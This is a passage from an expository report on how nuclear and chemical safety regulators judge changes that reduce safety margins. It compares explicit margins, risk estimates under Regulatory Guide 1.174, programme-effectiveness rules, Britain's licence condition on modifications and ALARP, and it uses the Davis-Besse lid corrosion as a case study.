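Beaulieu's main reason was consistency. When a safety analysis leaves margins implicit, evaluators have to search for them and will find different ones. He wanted analysts to state every relevant margin explicitly, and to say in the summary of the safety analysis whether the facility had any. The department would review that statement whenever the analysis changed. Evaluators could then look up the answer, which would save them time. He thought the commission's practice of tying margins to technical specifications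 could be a model for this.

Beaulieu also listed things that he did not count as margins of safety. One comes from a standard for sprinkler systems, which requires designers to assume a water pressure at least 10 per cent below what the supply can deliver. This leaves room for small modifications and for deterioration over the years. He called it a design margin that people expect to shrink, which seems reasonable because the allowance is meant to be used up.

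His exclusion of conservative calculations is harder to accept. In his example of a pressure relief valve, a change does not reduce the margin as long as the peak pressure in an upset stays below 400 psi. An operator could therefore drop a pessimistic assumption about the valve and, if the new calculation gave 399 psi, still answer "no" when asked whether the change reduces the margin. The commission's rule also ties approval to written limits, but under it, dropping the assumption would count as a change of method.

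Beaulieu's remedy also requires expressing a margin as two values. An analyst can do that for pressure or pounds of explosive, but not for the independence of two pumps. The commission's use of specific commitments is more helpful here, because a safety analysis can require separate rooms without quantifying the safety they provide. Someone still has to notice that the separation matters before an operator proposes to remove it.

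### Proposed changes to the reactor rule

The commission is considering whether to relax its criteria. It proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing on 1 July 2026, following a presidential order of May 2025, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners might review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) still described the overhaul as a proposal on 11 September.

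Two of the changes would affect the rule on plant modifications, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. Operators could use calculated risk to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also make some changes of method without the commission's review, which is now required, if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and estimating the uncertainty in the results.

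Calculated risk could provide the scale for "minimal" that Wallis found missing. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to apply the risk figures in its guidance on licence changes to the rule on modifications. The rule covers a defined set of accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, whereas the figures also include more severe ones. The commission said then that using such calculations would require more fundamental changes to the rule.

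The proposal on methods would matter more for unquantified margins. The commission had called control of methods "essential", especially because it was giving operators more freedom under the other criteria. If the proposal takes effect, an operator with an acceptable checking programme might be able to adopt the more realistic pressure model without asking for approval, even if the commission has never reviewed that model.

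## Third view: estimate the risk and judge the change by it

A margin matters only because it makes failure less likely. People who hold the third view conclude that an operator should estimate, even if only roughly, how much a change raises the chance of failure. That estimate should determine whether the change is acceptable and who needs to review it.

Supporters of this view argue that nobody avoids estimating. An engineer who calls a reduction "minimal" has already judged that it adds little risk, but a colleague cannot check that judgement without knowing what "little" means or what the judgement is based on. If the engineer writes down "one in 10,000" and gives reasons, the colleague can dispute either the figure or the reasons. The 1999 reactor rule already requires something like this for radiation doses, and supporters want to do the same for margins that have no existing scale.

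An estimate also lets an operator weigh a loss against a gain. In Sandia's exercise about removing all of a facility's radioactive material in one large load, the operator would compare the extra risk during the move with the risk of keeping the material for years, and might well find that moving it is less risky.

### A margin as a chance of failure

A probabilistic margin is the chance that the load on something exceeds its capacity. The lower the chance, the larger the margin.

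Suppose the load on a vessel averages 60 units and its capacity averages 100. Both vary around their averages in a bell curve, independently of each other, with a spread (standard deviation) of 10. The gap between capacity and load then averages 40, and its own spread is:

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

The vessel fails if the gap drops below zero, which is 40/14.1, or about 2.8 spreads below the average. On a bell curve, that happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

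| Vessel | Average load | Average capacity | Spread of each | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 100 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Weaker | 60 | 90 | 10 | 1.7% |
| More variable | 60 | 100 | 15 | 3.0% |
| Weaker and more variable | 60 | 90 | 15 | 7.9% |

Cutting the capacity to 90 makes failure about seven times as likely. Keeping the averages the same but widening both spreads to 15 makes it about thirteen times as likely. An analyst who knows exactly how much capacity a change removes, but has to guess the spread, may therefore miss the larger part of the risk.

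This supports estimating the risk, because an evaluator who looks only for lower capacity would notice the weaker vessel but might see nothing wrong with the more variable one. Cuts to inspection could easily increase variability. If a plant checks its valves less often, the typical valve may be as good as before while a few become much worse.

But it also shows why the estimates are fragile. Spreads depend on unusual cases, which engineers have seen least often. The calculation also assumes that load and capacity vary independently. If the accidents that produce the highest pressures also heat and weaken the steel, failure becomes more likely. A moderate link of this kind (a correlation of −0.5) would raise the original vessel's chance of failure from 0.2 per cent to about 1 per cent without changing any other figure in its row.

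### Thresholds for core damage

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it uses such estimates in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which engineers usually call Regulatory Guide 1.174. The 2018 edition is the guide's third revision, and the NRC still cited it in its 2026 proposal. The guide covers changes that already need NRC approval under other rules, and the NRC uses its numbers to help decide whether to allow them.

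The operator starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and how often each would occur. Adding up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor's fuel gives the core damage frequency. The operator then calculates how much the change would raise that frequency.

If the increase is below one in a million per reactor per year, the NRC will consider the change, generally without asking for the plant's total. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the NRC will consider the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000. It would not normally consider larger increases. The change must also meet a second set of thresholds, ten times lower, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

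The NRC describes these boundaries as approximate and gives itself some discretion near them. Operators who approve their own changes under schemes based on the guide do not have that discretion. If a change exceeds a threshold, they can submit it to the NRC with more information.

To apply these thresholds, the operator who wants to move two emergency pumps into one room would need to know how likely an event in that room is to disable both. Suppose the plant needs the pumps once in 100 years, and losing both would damage the core. If the chance that such an event has disabled them when they are needed is one in 100,000, the move adds one in ten million a year to the core damage frequency, which is far below the lowest threshold. If the chance is one in 1,000, the move adds one in 100,000 a year, which is at the top of the range that the NRC would normally consider. The operator cannot tell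 from its record which figure is right, so it cannot tell where the move falls against the thresholds.

The NRC expects operators to deal with this by trying reasonable alternative assumptions and showing that the change generally stays in the same range. If both figures for the shared room were reasonable, the pump move would fail that test. The operator would have to find better evidence about fires and burst pipes, or add protection. Supporters could fairly count this as a success, because the calculation shows what the operator needs to find out.

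### Why the NRC does not rely on the number alone

The guide requires any increase in calculated risk to be small, but this is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with the regulations, keep sufficient safety margins, be consistent with defence in depth, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. Defence in depth means having successive layers of protection, so that the public does not depend on any one of them.

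The NRC acknowledged that it could, in theory, have allowed operators to remove protections that barely reduced the calculated risk. It chose a stricter policy because the calculations were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry. Defence in depth is also meant to handle unforeseen failures, which analysts cannot model.

The operator judges defence in depth by seven considerations. For the pumps, one is whether the move introduces a new shared cause of failure or weakens an existing defence against one. The NRC wants a qualitative answer even if the risk model already includes some shared failures. Another consideration is whether the operator would rely too heavily on training, inspection or other programmes to make up for weaker equipment.

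Safety margins are sufficient if the plant still meets the engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or if revised criteria leave enough room for uncertainty. Engineers make nearly all these assessments of margins and defence in depth without quantifying risk.

The guide therefore combines an estimate with elements of the other views. Its margin condition relies largely on written criteria, as in the second view. Its questions about defence in depth often depend on whether a change "significantly" weakens a layer, and an estimate was supposed to replace words of that kind. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained instead that the "factors" in the draft might be too prescriptive. In its comment, which the NRC published with its responses, the institute also said that the commissioners had advised against formal criteria for adequate defence in depth.

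Training is an example of why the NRC needs the other conditions. A risk model can include the chance that a crew misreads an alarm, but someone still has to decide how much a cut in simulator training changes that chance. The NRC says that experts may disagree about how to model human performance, and that analysts cannot explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk. One of the seven considerations does cover whether a change makes human errors significantly more likely, including through its effect on training.

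### Davis-Besse

In 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their own tubes by 31 December, or to explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, would have had to shut its reactor down to inspect the tubes. The company asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, and it and the NRC compromised on mid-February.

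Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff used the five conditions for licence changes. In September 2001 they concluded that Davis-Besse met the first, compliance with the regulations, but failed the other four. They also drafted a shutdown order. The NRC then accepted the delay, and some officials said the decision rested partly on a risk estimate. The NRC had documented so little of its reasoning that GAO could not tell whether or how the plant had come to meet the other four conditions.

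On 7 March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had corroded through the six-inch steel to a stainless lining less than a third of an inch thick. The designers had never intended the lining to hold pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the plant would have depended on its backup systems to prevent a meltdown.

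GAO concluded that even the NRC's own estimate had exceeded the risk that the agency generally accepts. In its comments on a draft of the audit, the NRC (2004) replied that GAO had used the wrong number. The draft gave an increase in core damage frequency of about 5.4 in 100,000 per year. The NRC said that this was an intermediate figure for a plant that ran all year without an inspection, whereas Davis-Besse would run for only about seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year. Multiplying the two gives:

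5.4 in 100,000 × 0.13 ≈ 7 in a million

The NRC put the final figure at about 5 in a million. Under the current guide's thresholds, either result could be acceptable if the plant's total risk was low enough, but GAO's figure would normally be too high. The NRC reasonably argued that seven weeks of exposure carry less risk than a year, but GAO kept its conclusion.

The more serious problem with both figures is that the NRC left corrosion of the lid out when it estimated the chance that a cracked tube would cause an accident. In terms of the vessel example, it was badly wrong about the capacity. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low mainly because of this omission. They also faulted the NRC for not analysing the uncertainty, which they believed was large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

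The NRC answered that any risk assessment assumes the operator has provided complete and accurate information. It had understood that FirstEnergy had worked to clean the acid deposits off the lid. At the six similar plants with signs of leaks, the coolant had left small amounts of dry crystals without corroding the lids. The NRC added that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same damage. After later laboratory tests and analysis, the NRC (2004) reported that the reactor would probably have run safely for several more months. The delay may therefore have added little risk, but nobody could have relied on that in 2001, when the NRC did not know about the cavity.

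The conditions that the staff judged without numbers worked better at first. In September 2001 the staff objected that the required inspections left the insulation above the lid in place, so nobody could see all the places where tubes might leak. They treated missing knowledge as a reason for concern. But in its written reasons, a year after the decision, the NRC said that the plant had satisfied defence in depth because all three barriers against a release were intact. This judgement without numbers repeated the earlier mistake about the lid.

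A written limit did not reveal the problem either. The plant's licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and FirstEnergy later estimated the leak that caused the cavity at 0.025 gallons a minute. The licence also prohibited any leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary. GAO reported that the NRC wanted firmer proof of such a leak before ordering a shutdown, but could not get it while the reactor was running. The NRC replied that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft order.

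Much of the trouble came from how the organisations performed, which risk models leave out. The NRC later found that FirstEnergy had emphasised production over safety. The company's restart schedule had limited how much acid its staff could clean off the lid, and for more than a decade it had put off modifications that would have made inspection easier, mainly because of the cost. According to *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, a statement by the advocacy group Public Citizen, the NRC's inspector general found that the NRC had knowingly let the plant run with reduced margins for the industry's convenience.

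Supporters of the third view can fairly say that the NRC applied it poorly, since the agency's guide now calls for checks on the uncertainties that GAO's consultants thought the agency had neglected. But such checks help only if someone thinks of a cause missing from the estimate, whereas the staff's first objection did not depend on anyone imagining a cavity.

### The 2026 proposal on thresholds

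The presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments concentrate on credible and realistic risks. The NRC responded as part of the overhaul it proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Comments were due by 31 August, according to PolicyRisk, a website that lists federal rules.

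Under the proposal, designers would sort events that could start an accident, mainly by how often they expect each to happen. "Design basis events" would receive the strictest treatment, including conservative analysis and special quality controls on the equipment that deals with them. Less frequent events would count as "beyond design basis" and receive lighter treatment. Designers could stop considering some events if they were not credible and no regulation specifically covered them. The new definitions would apply to future applications, and existing plants could choose to adopt them.

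The thresholds would be in guidance, so an applicant could argue for a different approach without seeking an exemption. The NRC based them on the frequency of the initial event because using the frequency of a whole accident sequence would typically require a full risk assessment. This reduces the work of sorting, but plants have seldom or never experienced the events near the bottom threshold, so data are likely to be scarcest there, where the classification matters most.

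The NRC expects the new category to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in the analysis of rarer events. Some of that conservatism is an implicit margin, which a designer could remove by putting an event in a different category, without estimating how much protection the margin had provided.

The proposal to let operators use calculated risk under the rule on plant changes would require them to calculate how much a change increases the risk of both core damage and large early releases. They would have to use a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted for an earlier application. They would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, and the rule's other criteria would still apply.

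Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's staff review the calculation and the unquantified conditions together, whereas the proposal would let an operator judge both and make the change without asking the NRC. If the plant with two pumps did this, its own engineers would choose the figure for a fire in the shared room and decide whether the pumps were still independent enough.

The NRC argues that risk models have matured since 1999 and that using them would make decisions about changes more consistent and predictable. It thinks a very small increase in calculated risk could reasonably count as leaving a plant's basic safety case intact. It expects the whole overhaul to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

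Older work by an industry research organisation, EPRI's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), gives supporters some reason to think that the core damage thresholds are cautious. A total frequency of one in 10,000 per year stands in for a health objective, which is that a plant should add no more than two in a million per year to a neighbour's risk of dying from cancer. For one of the more severe accidents in a study of actual plants, EPRI put a neighbour's chance of fatal cancer at three in 10,000. If every case of core damage were that bad, the risk would be:

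1 in 10,000 × 3 in 10,000 = 3 in 100 million per year

This is nearly 70 times lower than the objective, so the estimate of core damage could be wrong by a large factor and the objective would still be met. But the objective covers only deaths, and a core damage accident could also contaminate land or force people from their homes. EPRI notes that the NRC did not intend these figures as licensing standards when it adopted them.

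Even advocates of risk metrics have wanted other protections alongside them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), which predates the NRC's proposal for plant changes, supports using risk metrics to license new reactors but says that they cannot provide reasonable assurance of safety on their own. The NRC's proposal keeps the other protections as conditions, but would often let the operator decide whether a change meets them.

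## Fourth view: hold operators to the effectiveness of their programmes

On this view, a regulator should let an operator change how its staff do their work, but require approval for any change that would leave them less able to do it, for example to put out a fire, warn the neighbours or catch a bad weld.

The first three views are hard to apply to the cut in simulator training from ten days a year to six, because they depend on either the wording of a document or a guess about the crews. Supporters of the fourth view point out that the ten days only mattered because they produced crews who could handle an emergency. An operator can test that ability more directly by giving a crew a simulated emergency and watching how it responds.

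A regulator can check a commitment about what people will do without measuring its benefit, just as it can check a commitment to keep two pumps in separate rooms. For example, checking whether a plant warned the local authorities within 15 minutes only requires timing the warning.

Programmes can also decline without anyone proposing a change, as experienced staff retire and drills become routine. A rule that applies only to changes would not cover this decline. Supporters therefore want operators to have a continuing duty to keep their programmes effective, as American reactor operators do for their emergency plans.

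An operator can keep a promise and still lose the capability it was meant to protect, and not every broken promise reduces capability. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to enforce the promise or protect the capability.

### Three reactor rules

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (current to June 2026) sets a different review trigger for each of three programmes at American power reactors. Quality assurance is the system for checking that people have designed, built and repaired things correctly. The security plans cover physical protection, guard training and the defence of computer systems. The emergency plan describes how the plant prepares for and responds to an emergency.

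| | Quality assurance, 50.54(a) | Security, 50.54(p) | Emergency plan, 50.54(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator needs approval if a change would… | reduce the commitments that the NRC accepted | decrease the effectiveness of a plan | reduce its capability to perform an emergency planning function |
| The NRC approves by… | letter, or by letting 60 days pass | amending the licence | amending the licence |
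| The operator reports other changes… | in its updates to the safety analysis | within two months | within 30 days, with a summary of its analysis |

The quality assurance rule requires a plant to get approval before it reduces what it has promised to do. A plant that has promised to audit each supplier every year needs approval to switch to every two years, even if the suppliers have made no mistakes for a decade. But it may not need approval to give the yearly audits to less experienced auditors, because it might not have promised anything about experience.

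This makes reductions fairly easy to recognise, and the rule also lists changes that do not count as reductions. An operator may adopt a newer quality assurance standard that the NRC has approved, even if it is less demanding on some point. It may also reorganise its staff, provided that the people who do the checking keep enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule. If an operator submits a reduction and the NRC does not reply within 60 days, the change counts as accepted.

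The security rule is about effectiveness but does not define it. An operator that wants fewer guards and more cameras has to judge whether its plan as a whole would work less well.

The emergency rule comes closest to the fourth view. It defines a reduction in effectiveness by what the operator could do in a radiological emergency, and it puts the burden of proof on the operator. Before making a change without approval, the operator must complete and keep an analysis demonstrating that the plan would be no less effective, and must show that the plan would still meet the NRC's planning standards. An operator that can't tell whether a change would make the plan less effective has not met that burden and needs approval. When a margin is unquantified, this differs considerably from a rule that leaves doubtful cases to the operator.

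The NRC used to approve reductions in emergency plans by letter. Its lawyers then advised that such reductions require a licence amendment, a more formal step that lets outsiders request a hearing.

Under a separate provision for simulator training, a reactor operator may not "decrease the scope" of its approved programme for retraining licensed control-room staff unless the NRC authorises it. An operator could argue that cutting the training from ten days to six does not decrease its scope, because six days could cover the same topics faster.

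### Ten more minutes

A reactor has a limited crew on shift at night, so in an emergency the operator calls in specialists from home. Its emergency plan sets a deadline for them to be ready to take over tasks such as estimating radiation doses. Suppose the approved deadline is 60 minutes, but traffic has become worse and the operator wants to extend it to 70.

The NRC's draft *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015) gives a ten-minute extension for traffic delays as an example of a change that could require approval. The NRC (2016) issued the final version the following July.

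A change must meet the planning standards and also keep the plan effective. Suppose the operator checks the standards and finds that the NRC would have accepted 75 minutes from a plant like this one. It might conclude that it has 15 minutes of margin and can use ten of them. The NRC rejected this reasoning, writing that "the concept of margin has no role" in these evaluations.

The operator also has to find out why the plan specified 60 minutes. If an earlier manager just liked to exceed the minimum, the operator may be able to show that 70 minutes would do no harm, though it must check that nothing now depends on the faster time. If the time was set to compensate for a small night crew, and the crew is still small, the longer time would probably make the plan less effective. The NRC describes a similar case in which a remote plant keeps extra people on shift because its specialists take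 a long time to arrive. Cutting the crew to match sister plants could make that plan less effective, even though the sister plants' plans are acceptable.

Next, the operator works through a detailed staffing analysis, which the NRC says must identify every task in each event it covers and the person responsible for it. Within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, the plant has to notify state and local authorities and recommend how to protect the public. Suppose the person who keeps the authorities informed also estimates doses until the specialists take over. Under the new promise, that person would do both jobs for another ten minutes. If the jobs interfere with each other, the crew is less capable even though every post is filled.

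The operator must answer yes or no to whether a change would make its emergency plan less effective. The NRC does not recognise "minor" reductions in effectiveness. The operator also cannot argue that an accident is unlikely, because the NRC regards emergency planning as a precaution that does not depend on the probability of an accident. If the answer is yes, the operator applies for a licence amendment. The NRC could still approve the amendment, either because it disagrees that the plan would be less effective or because it thinks the weaker plan would be good enough.

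The operator could avoid all this by buying a faster call-out system that gets the specialists to work within 60 minutes despite the traffic. Starting the clock later would not help, because the NRC also treats a change in how an operator measures the time as a possible reduction. The clock stops only when the specialists are doing their work or ready to take it over.

This rule seems much like the first view because it catches a change of ten minutes, but it lets the operator make visible cuts that leave its capability intact. If digital displays replace the people who used to update status boards by hand, the operator would generally not need the NRC's approval to cut those posts. In one of the NRC's firefighting examples, an operator wants to replace a full-time fire department at the plant with a brigade of staff who have other duties, backed by a fire department further away. The operator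 needs approval because its analysis shows that this would delay firefighting. In another example, an operator removes two posts that support the fire brigade. It doesn't need approval because its staffing analysis shows that the crew can still perform every function in the plan.

Looking at capability also helps when it is unclear whether a change would make people safer. For example, a plant could decide always to recommend evacuating everyone within five miles, whatever the wind direction. The NRC warned that this change could make people less safe, even though it looks cautious because more people would leave. Those upwind would face the dangers of an evacuation without avoiding any radiation.

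The rule still depends on the operator making the right comparison. According to the NRC, operators at three sites that closed permanently in 2013 misapplied it, some by assuming that the closure had already changed what their emergency plans needed to contain. The NRC wants operators to compare a proposed plan with the one it approved. They may not first set aside commitments they consider unnecessary and then compare the new plan with what is left.

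### When a single missed step matters

At the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, a specific administrative control is an action staff must take or a limit they must observe. The safety analysis relies on it as much as it would on a piece of safety equipment. Such a control is much narrower than a safety management programme such as fire protection.

Suppose the fire analysis for a storage room assumes that the room never holds more than 20 drums of waste, and the only control on the number is a worker who counts them. If the worker lets in a twenty-first drum, the analysis immediately stops covering the facility. The same facility has a fire protection programme that includes monthly inspections of the extinguishers. If someone misses one inspection, the contractor should correct the fault, but most of the programme still works.

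The department's guidance on technical limits reflects this difference. Failing to carry out a specific control immediately breaches the facility's limits. A lapse in a programme breaches them only if it is serious enough that the safety analysis no longer describes the programme correctly. This is sensible, since otherwise even minor lapses, such as a late form, would be breaches. But nobody has defined how many missed inspections amount to a breach, so a programme can become much less effective before anyone has to declare that it has failed.

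The department created specific administrative controls in response to a 2002 recommendation from the DNFSB. It put them into standards and guides but not into its nuclear safety rule, which defined only safety equipment. In 2018 the DNFSB asked the department to add them to the rule. The board accepted that equipment is generally preferable to relying on people, but noted that contractors sometimes need people to perform important safety functions. A definition in the rule would clearly make these controls part of the department's nuclear safety requirements. The board also worried more generally about leaving such matters to guides, which contractors do not have to follow. Practices had come to vary between sites, and the department could not easily enforce its recommendations.

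### How long a control may be missing

When equipment breaks or staff take it out of service for maintenance, the technical limits at the department's facilities typically state what the contractor must do and how soon. For example, the contractor might have an hour to post someone to watch for fires and 30 days to repair the sprinklers. The department calls these deadlines completion times.

A deadline is a useful way to control a loss that nobody can measure. Suppose fires start in a building about once in 50 years. The chance of one starting while the sprinklers are out for 30 days is:

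30 / (50 × 365) ≈ 0.16 per cent

The contractor may have little confidence in the figure of 50 years, but whatever the true rate, sprinklers out for 90 days leave the building exposed three times as long as sprinklers out for 30.

Someone still has to choose the deadline, and the department's guide told contractors to consider how important the missing safety function is and how risky it would be to keep operating. The DNFSB found that some deadlines appeared excessive and came with "no documented consideration of safety risk", but it did not say how many. It suggested adding these factors to the appendix of the department's rule. That might not have helped much, because the department maintained that the appendix created no new requirements.

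When a contractor discovers a flaw in its safety analysis, it may have to restrict operations for a long time. It is then supposed to send the department a "justification for continued operations", which temporarily changes the safety basis. The board pointed out that only guidance mentioned this document, so the rule did not require the department to approve it.

The NRC's guidance on emergency plans is looser still. Taking a resource out of service for maintenance does not count as a change to the plan if the plan's wording stays the same. The operator should keep the outage short or provide a workable substitute, but the guidance sets no general deadline.

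### Changes at chemical plants

The American rule for chemical plants covers a broad range of changes but leaves the decisions to the employer. Paragraph (l) of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 standard on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires an employer to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a hazardous process. Before making a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes needed to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up.

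The agency does not approve the changes, but it can inspect the plant and penalise an employer that lacks these procedures or ignores them. In this respect the rule fits the fourth view well, because it requires employers to have a working system for handling change.

The duty does not apply to a "replacement in kind", which the standard defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Employers therefore do not have to evaluate identical pumps and gaskets, but an incomplete specification can exempt other changes too. For example, if the specification gave no reaction time, an employer could install a slower relay without evaluating it.

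The standard's list does not mention staffing or reorganisation. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, recommended that the agency amend the standard to cover reorganisations, changes in staffing and experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. In 2009 the agency told its regional offices that the existing wording already covers organisational changes if they affect something on the list. An employer that cuts a shift from five people to four would need to evaluate the cut if the remaining four had to operate the plant differently.

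Employers can object that the agency could have listed staffing but did not. They can also object that people change jobs constantly, so a broad reading might require a safety evaluation for every resignation. The agency's reading largely avoids that problem, but it leaves a gap where the fourth view is supposed to be strongest, because an employer can replace experienced staff with novices without altering any chemical, machine or written procedure. California addressed part of this problem in 2017 by requiring oil refineries to assess staffing cuts before making them.

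### Promises kept on paper

Under the reactor rules, an operator can keep all its written commitments while its staff become less capable. The change process for emergency plans begins only when an operator decides to change the plan. It covers documents that establish the programme, but not lesson plans or training rosters. A plant could therefore lose its best instructor and shorten the lessons without evaluating either change, as long as the lessons remained consistent with the plan. The operator also judges its own changes. The NRC screens the reports it receives and reviews a sample of the changes, but it does not regard this as approval.

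Supporters reply that the change process is not the only protection. The Code of Federal Regulations requires people with no direct responsibility for running the emergency programme to review it, either every 12 months or when performance indicators and changes at the plant call for it. They must evaluate drills and capabilities as well as procedures, and review every part of the programme at least once every 24 months. If the NRC finds that it no longer has reasonable assurance that the plant could protect the public, the operator has four months to correct the problems. After that, the commission decides whether to shut the plant down or take other action.

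These protections are real, but the reviewers can be the operator's own employees, who report to its management. Davis-Besse is a reason for caution, because managers there had emphasised production over safety.

Performance indicators have a different weakness in that they may measure something easier than the function itself. Under the indicator for emergency notifications, a plant succeeded once it had reached the first outside organisation, but the regulations required it to be able to reach all of them within 15 minutes. The NRC therefore did not let operators rely on indicators alone to show that a change was harmless.

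Drills test the function more directly, but an operator can't run very many of them. Suppose a plant runs four drills a year and its crews fail 2 per cent of the time. Training then deteriorates until they fail 6 per cent of the time. The chance that the crews still pass all four drills in a year is:

0.94⁴ ≈ 78 per cent

Before the decline, the crews had a 92 per cent chance of passing all four drills (0.98⁴). Failures have become three times as likely, but in most years nobody would see one. If the crews failed half the time, they would pass all four drills only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Pass-or-fail drills are therefore good at exposing a programme that has collapsed, but they often miss one that is slowly getting worse.

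An operator can do better by recording how long each task takes. If the specialists used to be ready in 45 minutes and now take 57, they still meet a 60-minute promise, but the recorded times show the decline. Timing works less well for judgement, such as a crew's ability to recognise an accident it has never practised for.

It can also be hard to tell whether a programme is needed at all. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Eliminate Formal Margin Management Programs* (2016) recommended that plants drop their formal programmes for tracking margins. It argued that plants understood their margins well and that other monitoring and inspection already served the same purpose. On the fourth view, this is a legitimate argument, because the function matters more than the programme. But if two programmes can catch the same mistake, removing one removes a second chance to catch it, and that loss is hard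 to notice while the plant is running well.

The NRC (2026) has proposed allowing performance-based emergency planning for every type of reactor. It is already an option for small modular reactors and reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Such plans rely more on what an operator can demonstrate and less on prescribed arrangements, so the NRC would depend more on drills that can detect a gradual decline.

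## Fifth view: make the operator argue the case and scale review to the stakes

An operator usually knows its plant better than the regulator does, and the operator is the one that wants the change. People who hold the fifth view conclude that the operator should have to justify the change in writing to critics who have nothing to gain from it. The more harm a wrong justification could cause, the more independent and demanding those critics should be.

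This approach is attractive because nobody needs to know the size of the reduction. An engineer who wants to put two emergency pumps in one room can't estimate how much more likely they become to fail together, but can describe what would happen if they did. That is enough to send the proposal to the strictest review, where the operator has the burden of proof. The pumps stay where they are unless the operator can make a convincing case that a fire would leave one of them working.

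The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. At Davis-Besse, the NRC wanted firmer proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown. Under the fifth view, FirstEnergy would have had to show that the reactor's lid was sound.

### Britain's licence condition

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to every nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 22 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for controlling any modification or experiment that may affect safety. In April 2026 ONR reissued *LC22*, its guide for inspectors, which sets out what those arrangements should contain.

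The condition applies broadly because a modification is any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including replacements and repairs. An engineer who fits a slower relay is therefore making a modification, even if no document specified a reaction time. An analyst who drops a pessimistic assumption from the safety case is also making one, even though the plant has not changed.

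The licensee sorts modifications by their importance to safety, typically into four categories. The top category includes proposals that could substantially increase radiological risk "if poorly conceived or executed". One sign is a possible dose of more than 5 millisieverts beyond the site, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in two years. These proposals usually need ONR's approval in advance. The second category covers changes that could cause a significant but less serious increase, and the licensee tells ONR about them. Changes in the third could not create a significant hazard even if botched, and ONR does not normally need to consider them. Changes in the fourth could not affect nuclear safety.

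The licensee therefore has to assess how serious the consequences would be if its engineers were wrong about the change, regardless of what they expect to happen. Inspectors also check that the licensee has assumed that no safety system would intervene. It could not, for example, classify the pump move as minor on the grounds that a third system would probably cool the reactor. It may take limited credit for a proven system, but only if the change clearly cannot affect that system.

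Proposals in the higher categories go to independent assessors and to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. ONR can set a hold point, which the licensee may not pass without ONR's formal consent, and it can halt work that has already begun. Inspectors look for licensees that have split a large modification into smaller ones to keep it out of a high category. They also check whether the licensee has considered the combined effect of its modifications, including any new way for one event to disable several systems.

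Sorting by consequence is difficult at a reactor, where almost any work on the emergency cooling could be disastrous if done badly enough. A licensee that applied the rule literally would put new bolts for a pump in the top category, and the regulator would face the same flood of trivial changes as under the first view. In practice someone has to judge how badly the work could credibly go, which is still easier than estimating a tiny probability, because engineers can trace what would happen if a bolt sheared. But the licensee makes that judgement first, and ONR's inspectors check only a sample.

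### Removing a protection that is already there

The operator's argument must also meet a legal standard. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

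No court has said how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reports that John Locke, a former head of Britain's workplace safety regulator, once suggested a factor of about two where the risk to the public is low and about ten where it is higher. ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative. It expects operators to say what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they should not do it, and it does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as sufficient on its own.

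The pumps show why. Moving them into one room would add somewhere between one in ten million and one in 100,000 a year to the chance of core damage, on the figures used earlier. Suppose that such an accident would do £10 billion of harm, and that keeping the second room costs the operator £50,000 a year. The yearly value of keeping the pumps apart is then between:

£10 billion × 1 in 10 million = £1,000

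£10 billion × 1 in 100,000 = £100,000

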